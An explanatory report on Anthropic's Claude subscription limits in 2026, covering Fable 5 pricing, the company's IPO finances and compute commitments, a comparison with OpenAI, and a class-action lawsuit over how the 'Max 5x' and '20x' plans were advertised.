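Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions until June 22 and then charge for it through usage credits, unless it had enough capacity to keep the model in subscriptions. Days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model over security and export concerns, Tom's Guide reported. When Fable 5 came back, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly limit on it until July 7. Anthropic extended that date to July 12 and then to July 19, according to Noqta, a technology site, and said it intended to include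 the model permanently once capacity allowed.

Subscribers had a good alternative by then. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) considered OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol in the same class as Fable. OpenAI had just suspended its five-hour limit for paying users, while Anthropic's customers still did not know when they would lose access to its best model. Willison thought this uncertainty alone was driving people to OpenAI.

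On July 18, two days before the charges were due to start, Anthropic relented for its more expensive plans. From July 20, Max and premium Team seats would include Fable 5 for up to half of their limits. Pro and standard Team subscribers would have to use credits, and Anthropic gave them a one-time $100 credit, enough for fewer than four sessions like the one above. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model.

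The reversal was therefore only partial. paddo writes that Anthropic metered Fable 5 in July and backed down within two weeks. But according to these dates, Max subscribers never had to pay by the token for their included share, while Pro subscribers have had to ever since. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* presented the same announcement as a cut, partly because it expected the 50% increase in weekly limits to end that day, but Anthropic extended the increase.

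The same rules apply to later Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Max subscribers can still use half of their weekly limit on them, and each Fable request takes a larger share of that limit than a request to another model. This partly protects Anthropic from the cost of its most expensive model.

Anthropic had used the same approach in May for outside agent programs such as OpenClaw, which can run on a Claude subscription without a person at the keyboard. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), Anthropic let these programs back onto paid plans but gave them a separate monthly credit. In both cases it limited the most expensive use without changing the monthly fee.

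### Cheaper tasks and bigger bills

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about threefold a year for a set of competition mathematics problems and up to a thousandfold a year for some levels of performance.

This would soon have solved Anthropic's problem if developers had kept doing the same tasks to the same standard. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day, with 90% of users below $12. At Epoch AI's rate, the $6 would have fallen to about 50 cents within a year.

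Instead it more than doubled. On April 28, 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the average to $13 and of the 90% mark to $30, according to Clawback's *Anthropic just doubled their own Claude Code cost estimate* (2026), although token prices had not changed. The monthly figure rose even more, from $50–60 to $150–250, so developers were also using the agent on more days. Part of the increase may come from people switching to more expensive models, since the 2025 monthly figure was for Sonnet 4.

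Developers tend to spend the savings on better models and larger jobs. At JetBrains, a new top model accounted for 45% of all token use within two weeks of its release. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a company whose developers doubled their output when told to, while its spending on AI rose at least twentyfold. According to TechSpot, another company spent $500 million on Claude in one month after failing to set limits for its employees.

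Prices have also fallen for the newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the latest Fable at $8 for input, $40 for output and 20 cents for cached input. The session that cost $27 with Fable 5 in June costs about $11 with Fable 5.2. Most of the saving comes from cached input, which was five times as expensive on Fable 5. Hardware is improving too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of the world's AI chips to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

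The 2025 and 2026 figures show that each subscriber's use doesn't stay the same, so lower costs may not allow a more generous limit. Even so, SemiAnalysis expects a model as good as Opus 4.8 to eventually be profitable at around $20 a month. That would help subscribers who are content with last year's model, but the heaviest users are the least likely to settle for it.

### Do subscriptions lose money?

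Anthropic almost certainly loses money on a subscriber who uses their full allowance. Even if providing that usage costs Anthropic only a tenth of the API price, it spends $670 a month on a subscriber who pays $200. It could still profit on subscriptions overall if enough subscribers use much less.

The average developer looks affordable for Anthropic on the $100 and $200 plans. Someone who uses $200 of tokens a month at API prices, the middle of Anthropic's range for companies, costs Anthropic between $20 and $50, which leaves at least $50 from either subscription. Anthropic would at best break even on the same usage under the $20 Pro plan, so a busy professional on Pro may be less profitable than a moderate user of the $200 plan. Many Pro subscribers use Claude much less than that, though, and their unused allowance doesn't carry over to the next week.

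Suppose some subscribers to the $200 plan use their full allowance and the rest use $200 of tokens a month at API prices. If serving them costs 25% of the API price, Anthropic loses money on the plan when more than about 9% of subscribers use their full allowance. If it costs 10%, the threshold is 28%. Under the earlier promotional limits, the thresholds were 8% and 23%, so the cut slightly raises the share of heavy users the plan can support without losing money.

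Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of $200 subscribers reach the weekly limit. The company's 2025 estimate of under 5% of subscribers would make the plan safely profitable, but that estimate is old and also covered the cheaper plans. People choose the $200 plan because they expect to use Claude a lot. Unlike the companies' developers, whose employers pay for every token, they pay a flat fee and have no reason to hold back before reaching the limit.

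The analyst Evans (2026) considers it clear that inference as a whole has a positive gross margin. Subscriptions could still lose money for a long time without making Anthropic's overall inference business unprofitable, because more than 80% of the company's annualized revenue comes from its API business, according to Fireside Alpha.

Heavy subscribers may also help to sell the API. A developer who gets used to Claude Code on a personal plan may persuade an employer to buy it, and the employer pays for every token. Companies spend an average of about $200 a month per developer, of which Anthropic keeps $150 to $180 after computing costs. Depending on those costs, three to ten such developers make up for one subscriber who uses a full $200 plan. A heavy user who introduces Claude Code to a medium-sized software team could easily bring in that many. There are no public figures on how often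 this happens, and companies that would have bought Claude anyway don't count.

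## Can Anthropic afford the computing power it has ordered?

Anthropic can pay for the computing power it has ordered for the next year, even if its revenue stops growing. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, its orders will cost an average of about $117 billion a year, which exceeds its current annualized revenue of $81 billion. To cover those costs as easily as it covers today's, Anthropic needs about two and a half times its current revenue by 2029.

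### Revenue and profit in 2026

Anthropic's annualized revenue reached about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, nine times its level at the end of 2025. The company disclosed the figure on November 10 in its second amendment to the S-1, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic multiplies customers' usage charges for the past 28 days by 13, then adds 12 times a month's subscription fees. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, calculates that the figure was about $71 billion a month earlier. Because the figure is annualized, one busy month can add billions to it. Anthropic warns investors that this growth will slow, possibly sharply.

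The quarterly accounts depend less on a single month:

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the quarter before | – | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.42 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

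(The first quarter's costs and operating result are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.)

At the end of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026, it earned more than two dollars for each dollar spent and reported its first operating profit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The charge required no cash in that quarter.

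Excluding the donation charge and employees' stock pay, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $2.46 billion in the third quarter, or 15% of revenue. The profit was slightly higher than in the second quarter, but the margin fell from 19%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

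Anthropic's gross margin may have been roughly 80% in the first half, before other direct costs such as customer support. Its filing lists $8.9 billion of computing costs for the period. Downing estimated that only a third of that went to serving customers, which would be about 18% of revenue. The margin depends on how Anthropic divides its computing costs between research and customers.

Claude Code's share of revenue is hard to isolate because some users pay by subscription and others by the token. According to Fireside Alpha, more than 80% of Anthropic's annualized revenue came from its API business. If that still held in October, all of Anthropic's subscriptions, including those of people who don't use Claude Code, brought in less than $16 billion a year, so the weekly limit applies to a fairly small part of the business.

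### Cash and the share sale

Anthropic's accounts also show an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, but this has little to do with its ability to pay. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When its shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss even though it spent no cash. Changes of this kind also made up $21.9 billion of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss.

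The cash figures are much better. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings. In May it raised $65 billion from investors. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, said that round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. By the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line.

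Anthropic then went public, having planned to sell shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that strong demand raised the price to $83 on November 18, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders were due to sell about 3% of the shares on offer and keep that money. If they did, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees, and its available funds rose to roughly $226 billion.

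That was a little less than some people expected. In October, Tully had written about a sale of about $100 billion at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. But at $1.5 trillion, 1% of Anthropic is worth $15 billion, more than the $13.3 billion a year that Lambda and Nscale will cost together once both sites are running. As long as investors value the company at close to $1.5 trillion, it can pay for a lot of computing power by selling a small additional stake.

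### How much has Anthropic ordered?

The published totals range from $135 billion to $900 billion, mainly because they count different things.

AFP gave the lowest figure. In its September 1 story on the Lambda deal, which Hürriyet Daily News carried, it counted at least $135 billion of computing deals in 2026. AFP didn't list them, but four deals with published prices add up to exactly that sum:

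- SpaceX: $45 billion
- Nscale: $45 billion
- Lambda: $35 billion
- Volta Infra Holdings: $10 billion

ServerNews' *Anthropic заплатит Nscale $45 млрд за аренду облачных ИИ-мощностей* (2026) gives the SpaceX and Volta prices. Volta was a week old when it signed, according to Stanciuc. If these are the four deals, AFP left out Amazon's April agreement, worth more than $100 billion over ten years. Including it would have raised the total to at least $235 billion.

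Anthropic's share sale forced it to publish much more, and the totals grew as reporters and then the company itself added further contracts.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | At least $135 billion | AFP's count, probably four deals |
| September 29 | $518 billion | Computing bill in the prospectus details |
| October 26 | Up to $567 billion | Planned spending on computing |
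| October 27 | $630 billion | Seven service contracts and equipment leases |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

*Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) gives the September figure. For October, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lower number and Tully gives the higher one. Anthropic left the overall total blank in its first public filing, so the jump to $895.4 billion a week later doesn't mean it bought another $265 billion of computing that week. Some commitments did grow in that time, including its minimum payments to Google, which rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

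The $900.9 billion is almost entirely for computing and related infrastructure. The Lambda and Nscale deals make up about 9% of it. The total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments under contracts without a fixed price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

### What happens if a supplier is late, or demand falls?

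The commitments in these filings are future payments rather than current debts. The total includes rent on unfinished data centers, and Anthropic generally starts paying when the capacity becomes available. SpaceX, for example, charged Anthropic a reduced fee in May and June while it was still bringing machines into service, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If Lambda and Nscale also charge on delivery, neither will cost Anthropic much before the second half of 2027.

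If a supplier is late, Anthropic therefore stands to lose customers more than cash. About $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on conditions or include a right to end the contract, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Suppliers may still have to raise money, secure a site or obtain permits. If they fail, the contract can end, as Nscale's can. Nearly all of this conditional capacity is due after September 2027.

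Falling demand is more dangerous because many of the contracts are take-or-pay, like Nvidia's lease in Texas, so Anthropic owes a minimum amount however little it uses. It has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon on such terms, with some contractual exceptions. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion in contracts in the October filing.

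The suppliers insist on these terms because they borrow against the contracts. In *Anthropic Just Committed $35 Billion to Compute*, Ehsan (2026) compares the arrangement to a lease rather than a utility bill.

SpaceX is the big exception, because either side can end its two agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can give notice on the first from January 2027 and on the second from March. The agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and they cover Anthropic's most expensive capacity. If demand fell, Anthropic could cut up to $37 billion a year from its costs within months and keep the cheaper machines. But if SpaceX ended the agreements next spring, Anthropic would lose that capacity before the first data hall in Texas is ready.

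The notice period may also make the commitments look smaller than what Anthropic will probably pay. The November 2 filing put payments for the year to September 2027 at $69.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors attributes $45.8 billion of that to longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion to conditional ones. The remaining $19.7 billion is about what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if both agreements ended at the first opportunity. If Anthropic counted the SpaceX agreements that way, keeping them until the end of September 2027 would add as much as $15 billion to the total.

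### When the bills arrive

EconoTimes gives enough detail from the filing to divide the $900.9 billion into three periods:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic will almost certainly sign more contracts, so the drop after 2030 is misleading. The middle row is the hardest to afford. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, $117 billion of computing would require about $200 billion of revenue a year. Revenue would have to grow from $81 billion by a little over 40% a year to reach that level by spring 2029, the middle of the period. Anthropic grew by more than that in the third quarter alone, but few companies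 of its size have kept up such a rate for long.

The Lambda and Nscale contracts together cost $13.3 billion a year, which is 16% of October's annualized revenue and 11% of the average annual bill for 2027 to 2030. Anthropic could afford those two even if its revenue stopped growing, and they become a problem only in combination with all its other contracts.

Anthropic has $226 billion available if it raises no more money. Its commitments to the end of 2030 come to $452 billion. Its other cash costs, mostly staff and sales, ran at about $18.5 billion a year in the third quarter. If they stay at that rate, they will add $79 billion, bringing the total to about $530 billion.

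| Revenue from October 2026 | Revenue by the end of 2030 | Left of the $226 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a quarter and stays there | $258 billion | −$46 billion |
| Stays at $81 billion a year | $344 billion | $40 billion |
| Grows 20% a year | $520 billion | $216 billion |

Anthropic could thus get through four years without any growth despite its $900 billion commitment, but the margin is thin. The $40 billion in the middle row would disappear if a quarter of the payments without a fixed price came due before 2031, or if other costs kept rising as they have so far. If Anthropic had bought far more computing than its customers wanted, it would also find it hard to raise more money when it needed it.

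### Has Anthropic promised money it doesn't have?

As soon as the Lambda deal became public, critics said Anthropic would probably need to raise money to pay for it. Neil Campling, a market strategist, called the deal "another example of how we're likely to need that IPO to raise money". Ehsan, who quoted him on September 2, argued that Anthropic was committing money it had not yet raised, and would owe just as much if investors lost interest in AI or a new model disappointed.

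Campling was wrong about the Lambda deal itself. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Tully, and Lambda will cost less than $6 billion a year. But Campling had a point about Anthropic's commitments as a whole. The company could not have paid for all of them from its savings in September, and it still can't after the largest share sale in history.

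The sale removed the most immediate worry, but Anthropic still faces the mismatch Kahn describes between fixed costs and customers who can leave. So far, customers' spending has risen very quickly. Those Anthropic already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026. The number of customers who had paid at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. But Ehsan points out that revenue from usage can fall as fast as it rose, and a customer with no minimum purchase can switch to a cheaper model in an afternoon.

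The case for the orders is that ordering too little is also expensive. If Anthropic paid the price of SpaceX's Colossus 1 for all its short-term capacity in the third quarter, that capacity cost $5.0 billion. At Lambda's or Nscale's price, it would have cost about $1.7 billion, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $2.8 billion instead of a loss. Customers it has to turn away may also sign with a rival and stay there.

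Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, takes a position between the two. Anthropic's finances are in good shape, but it needs revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup its spending. If revenue keeps growing exponentially, it will easily cover the orders, so Williams regards the third quarter's slower growth as the biggest open question. October's jump from $71 billion to $81 billion is encouraging, since 14% in a month is faster than the third-quarter pace, but one month is very little evidence.

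Anthropic also gets help from companies that profit from its orders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom is financing Anthropic's chip rent with $42 billion of notes. Anthropic doesn't have to pay the 9% interest in cash, but the interest compounds, and on the full amount it would add more than $22 billion in five years. Google has promised $30 billion of funding that it can tie to revenue targets. That makes the money least reliable when Anthropic would most need it, because weak revenue would also cause Anthropic to miss the targets.

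Anthropic may also need cash earlier than the averages suggest. Under Anthropic Direct, its new plan for dedicated data centers, the company buys some of the chips itself instead of renting them. Chips and other equipment account for around 80% of a data center's cost, according to Tully. An owner normally pays for them near the start, while a tenant spreads the cost over years. The plan should make computing cheaper in the long run, and Anthropic expects to use it to replace its short-term capacity. Given this plan, the recent share sale looks more like a way to pay for those chips than a rescue.

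### How does OpenAI compare?

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and made an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion.

The revenue figures are not directly comparable. Many companies buy Claude through a cloud partner such as Amazon or Google, which keeps part of the price. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and treats the partner's share as a cost. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue, while a company that counts only what it receives reports $80. The profit is the same under either method, so Anthropic's method makes its revenue look larger and its profit margin look smaller.

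The method of counting partner sales changes OpenAI's annualized revenue by about $20 billion. In September, news outlets widely reported that revenue as $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this figure had been adjusted upward to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does, and that OpenAI's own figure was about $50 billion. On the same basis, the two companies were almost level at the end of September, with about $70 billion for OpenAI and $71 billion for Anthropic. Adjusting OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion raises it to $14 billion, which cuts Anthropic's lead by more than half.

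Anthropic has probably moved ahead of OpenAI since then. It added $10 billion of annualized revenue in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, but OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

The difference in profit remains however the companies count their sales. They may define "adjusted" differently, but that could hardly explain a gap of more than $13 billion in one quarter. OpenAI has to use investors' money to cover its current losses, while Anthropic can save most of what it has raised for future computing bills. Mowshowitz notes that by October Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

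### Did the share sale give Anthropic a reason to cut the limit?

Anthropic's plan to go public may have been one reason for the cut. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, so it was already preparing to go public when it chose the new weekly limit, and it knew that investors would soon examine its costs. In the filing, Anthropic tells investors that its agents use more computing than its other products and that computing is its largest operating expense. Investors would therefore have an obvious reason to ask about a generous flat-fee plan for a coding agent.

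The rest is conjecture, and the numbers offer little support for it. The cut applied to only the last 17 days of the third quarter, the final quarter investors could see before the sale. If it saved 25 to 50 megawatts, as the rough estimate for Claude Code suggests, it reduced that quarter's costs by between $20 million and $120 million, depending on whether Anthropic saved ordinary capacity or SpaceX's. Even the higher figure would have made little difference to a $567 million operating loss. Anthropic also recorded $2.0 billion of charges for its donation program that quarter, so it was evidently not trying to make the result look as good as possible.

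The dates also fit the theory poorly. Anthropic submitted its draft less than three weeks after the 50% increase began, then kept the increase for another three and a half months, extending it four times. Investors buying shares at these prices care more about growth than about a small saving. A lower limit might help growth if subscribers bought usage credits, since Anthropic multiplies usage charges by 13 when calculating annualized revenue, but it would hurt growth if they left for OpenAI.

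A longer-term financial motive is more plausible. Over a full year, the same saving comes to between $0.4 billion and $2.5 billion, and the upper figure is 25% of Anthropic's annual adjusted operating profit at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic would have had that reason to limit the subscribers who cost it the most even if it had stayed private.

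## How did users, rivals and Anthropic respond after the announcement?

Many subscribers complained about the cut, but there are no public figures on how many left because of it. OpenAI used the moment to advertise the weekly limit of its own coding agent, Codex. Anthropic kept the new weekly limit, and on October 30 it began removing the five-hour limit for subscribers to its $200 plan. A week later, a federal judge let a lawsuit over Anthropic's advertising of the Max plans go ahead.

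### What subscribers did

The best-documented examples of how people cope with the weekly limit come from that lawsuit. They predate the cut, so they show what subscribers do when they reach the limit, but not how many responded that way in September.

Karl Kahn, the first plaintiff, is a subscriber from Washington, D.C. (and not the Kahn who wrote about Anthropic's S-1). He started on Pro in June 2025 and bought a bigger plan each time he ran into the limits, moving to the $100 plan in January 2026 and the $200 plan in April. He budgeted and monitored his use, but within weeks of the last upgrade he was reaching the weekly limit again and had to stop work, ration his use or buy more. Solomon Smith, the second plaintiff, also rationed or postponed work after upgrading to the $100 plan.

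Other people split their work among several companies' AI tools. paddo thinks, without offering data, that professionals often subscribe to three or four AI plans and are loyal to none. For them, a 17% cut is a reason to use Codex more, on a plan they already pay for. This shift would not appear in cancellation counts. It might help Anthropic in the short run, because the company would collect the same fee and serve fewer tokens, but someone who stops relying on Claude Code may well drop it later.

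Forum posts can't show how common any of this was, because angry subscribers are more likely to post than those who never reach the limit, and some who say they are leaving will stay.

Revenue figures are not much better evidence of whether subscribers left. Anthropic's annualized revenue still grew by about $10 billion in October, the first full month after the cut, so customers as a whole did not leave. However, subscriptions bring in less than a fifth of the total. If one subscriber in ten had left, the loss would have been at most $1.6 billion, which growth in API sales could easily have offset. OpenAI's annualized revenue hardly changed in October and November, so there is no sign of a mass move to Codex, but a shift of about $1 billion would be hard to detect in such a rough figure.

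### OpenAI's comparison with Codex

On August 31, two days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's Codex lead said that OpenAI's 20x plan gave 20 times the weekly use of Plus, a cheaper plan, and had no five-hour limit. Both points targeted Claude's $200 plan, on which "20x" referred to the usage allowed in a single five-hour session.

A rival made this claim when it stood to gain customers, and the claim gives only a ratio. Twenty times a small allowance can be less than ten times a large one, so the ratio doesn't show which company's subscribers can do more work.

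The June test by SemiAnalysis gives some independent support. If OpenAI's allowance had not changed by September, a month of full use on its $200 plan was worth about twice as much at API prices as a month on Anthropic's $200 plan at the new standard limit. But each company sets its own API prices, so a dollar spent on tokens may buy more work from one than from the other.

If Plus offers the advertised twentieth of the $14,000 measured in that test for OpenAI's $200 plan, it is worth $700 a month. Claude Pro is worth $670, a tenth of the $6,700 estimated for Anthropic's $200 plan, based on the weekly ratio Anthropic has advertised since the autumn. On these rough numbers, the cheaper plans are about equal, and OpenAI is more generous only to its heaviest users.

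The five-hour limit is no longer a difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's $200 plans. OpenAI suspended its limit in July, and Anthropic began removing the one on its $200 plan on October 30. If OpenAI has kept the terms its Codex lead described, the main remaining difference is the weekly multiple, which is 20 on one plan and 10 on the other.

### The lawsuit over "5x" and "20x"

Kahn sued Anthropic in the federal court for the Northern District of California on June 14, 2026, so the case predates the September cut. In the proposed class action, Kahn asks to represent people in the United States who have bought either Max plan on Claude's website or desktop app since April 9, 2025. Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* reports a September 8 filing by a group of users, probably the enlarged complaint that added Smith.

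Anthropic's sales page invited customers to choose "5x or 20x more usage than Pro". According to the lawsuit, buyers took this to mean usage over the month they were paying for, or at least over a week. Kahn's lawyers explain in their *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) how they worked out what buyers actually got:

1. In July 2025, Anthropic sent separate emails to subscribers of each plan about the new weekly limits. Each email gave the expected weekly hours for the recipient's own plan only, so no single subscriber could compare the plans.
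2. The lawyers put the three emails' estimates for the Sonnet 4 model side by side.
3. They divided each Max plan's range by Pro's 40–80 hours. The $100 plan gave 3.5 times as much as Pro and the $200 plan gave six times as much.
4. For the advertised multiples to hold over a week, the $100 plan would have needed 200–400 hours and the $200 plan 800–1,600.

The division uses Anthropic's own numbers, although these were only estimates for older models. The ratios are the same at both ends of each Sonnet 4 range, which suggests Anthropic calculated the hours from allowances in those proportions.

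The figure for Opus 4 is less certain because Anthropic gave Pro subscribers no hours for that model. The lawyers assumed that Pro had a fifth of the $100 plan's hours, or three to seven a week, which would mean the $200 plan gave six to eight times Pro's use. This assumption favors Anthropic because it is based on the "5x" claim disputed in the lawsuit. If the ratio for Opus was 3.5, as it was for Sonnet, the $200 plan gave only four to six times as much use as Pro.

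A subscriber quoted in the complaint compared usage logs after moving from the $100 plan to the $200 one and found that the new plan gave 1.4 to 2.5 times as much weekly use. That range fits the lawsuit's version much better, since the emails imply 1.7 times as much and the advertised multiples imply four times.

The complaint also challenges a label on the sign-up page that promised a 50% saving on the $200 plan. That plan would halve the cost per unit of usage if it provided four times the usage of the $100 plan. But the lawyers calculated that an hour of Sonnet 4 cost slightly more on the $200 plan, at 9 to 19 cents, than on the $100 plan, at 8 to 16 cents.

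### Why the bigger plan can run out first

Someone who fills every session reaches the weekly limit sooner on a more expensive plan, because sessions grow faster than the weekly allowance. Suppose a week on Pro has room for 20 full sessions, a number chosen only for illustration. The lawsuit's ratios then give:

| Plan | One full session, Pro = 1 | Weekly allowance, in Pro sessions | Full sessions per week |
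|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Max, $100 | 5 | 70 | 14 |
| Max, $200 | 20 | 120 | 6 |

Subscribers on the $200 plan can still do far more work than the others before they reach their limit. But someone who upgrades to avoid running out may find that the weekly usage bar fills faster than before, as several people in the complaint describe. One wrote "i feel cheated" after using half of the week's allowance in under 36 hours.

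Kahn found that one full session on the $200 plan could use 15% of his weekly limit, so the limit would cover between six and seven full sessions a week. If he measured this after the promotion began on May 13, the same session would use 18% of the new standard weekly limit.

Anthropic lowered the weekly limit by the same proportion on every plan, so the September cut did not change the ratios at issue in the case. A plan with six times Pro's weekly allowance before September 14 still had six times as much afterwards. Winning the case would not restore the promotional limits.

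### Anthropic's answer and the November ruling

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that its plan terms clearly referred to extra use per session and that any other conclusion required "impermissible leaps", according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026). In September it added that the plaintiffs were ignoring the wording of its promises. In its filing, Anthropic called the case a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception", according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

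Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ruled on Anthropic's motion to dismiss on November 6 (Justia, *Order on Motion to Dismiss*). At this stage, a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and asks whether they could support a claim. Under California's consumer law, the test for advertising is whether a significant portion of consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. Courts rarely dismiss a case on that ground so early, so Anthropic's argument was hard to win.

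Tse found the plaintiffs' reading plausible because customers pay by the month. Anthropic had put an asterisk after "more usage", but the note on the sales page mentioned only that limits applied. The judge said the explanation that the multiples were per session was "two hyperlinks away" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*).

| Claim | Position after November 6 |
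|---|---|
| California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, Smith | Goes ahead |
| The same law, Kahn | Fails for now, for lack of detail on personal rather than commercial use |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Goes ahead |
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead |
| California's unfair competition and false advertising laws | Fail for now |
| Unfairly tightening limits during a billing period | Fails for now |

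The claim in the last row is the part of the case most similar to the September cut, which also took effect partway through most subscribers' billing month. Tse rejected that claim but allowed the plaintiffs to amend everything that had failed.

Many other Claude Code users could face the same difficulty with the consumer law as Kahn, because it protects people who buy something for personal, family or household use, and a coding agent is often a tool for work. But Tse rejected Anthropic's broader argument that a Claude subscription is neither a good nor a service and so falls outside the law.

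The plaintiffs had until December 2 to file an amended complaint. If they did not, Anthropic had to answer the existing one by December 16, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026). The ruling did not establish that Anthropic had misled anyone, and the case was still a proposed class action.

If the case gets further, the size of the shortfall will probably be harder to prove than its existence. The proposed class goes back to April 2025, but until August 28 of that year, no weekly limit kept buyers from getting the full multiple in every session. For later buyers, the shortfall depends on the weekly ratios between the plans, which may have changed since the 2025 emails.

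### From Max 20x to Ultra

On October 30, a week before the ruling, Anthropic renamed its Max 5x plan Max and its Max 20x plan Ultra. The prices stayed at $100 and $200, and the weekly limits did not change, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

Anthropic also started removing the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts. Most existing subscribers were in the first group to have it removed and didn't need to do anything. Newer accounts may keep the limit until Anthropic verifies them, which it says is a precaution against fraud and abuse.

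This change lets Ultra subscribers use their weekly allowance faster but does not increase it. If the allowance covers five full sessions, as estimated, the old five-hour limit spread it over at least 20 hours, because the fifth session could not start sooner. A subscriber running many agents can now use the whole allowance in one afternoon and then have to wait almost a week for the next one.

The new plan descriptions also state weekly usage as a multiple of Pro's. In mid-November, Anthropic promised Max subscribers on its help page five times Pro's usage "every five hours and every week". Ultra now has ten times Pro's weekly usage.

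| Plan | Old advertised multiple | Weekly, from the 2025 emails | Weekly, as advertised in November 2026 | Monthly price per unit of Pro's weekly use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 1x | 1x | 1x | $20 |
| Max, $100 | 5x | 3.5x | 5x | $20 |
| Ultra, $200 | 20x | 6x | 10x | $20 |

If the weekly limits really stayed the same on October 30, the old Max plans must already have had five and ten times Pro's weekly allowance. Either Anthropic had raised the ratios since July 2025, or its estimates in hours never matched the allowances exactly. If the ratios rose, the $100 plan eventually met its "5x" claim for weekly usage too, but the $200 plan's weekly allowance was still only half of what "20x" implies.

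The last column of the table shows that the volume discount has disappeared. Each plan costs $20 for each multiple of Pro's weekly usage, so two Max subscriptions provide the same weekly total as one Ultra subscription at the same price. Ultra also lets subscribers work without five-hour breaks.

Anthropic may have rewritten the descriptions because of the lawsuit, since stating a weekly multiple addresses the plaintiffs' main complaint, or it may have just wanted clearer names. The October change doesn't end the case, because it applies to new advertising and doesn't undo earlier sales.

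### Did Anthropic keep its August promise?

In the August 29 thread, Anthropic promised changes that would make users feel they were getting more "while having more visibility and control of your usage". The October change partly fulfills that promise, mostly for subscribers who pay $200.

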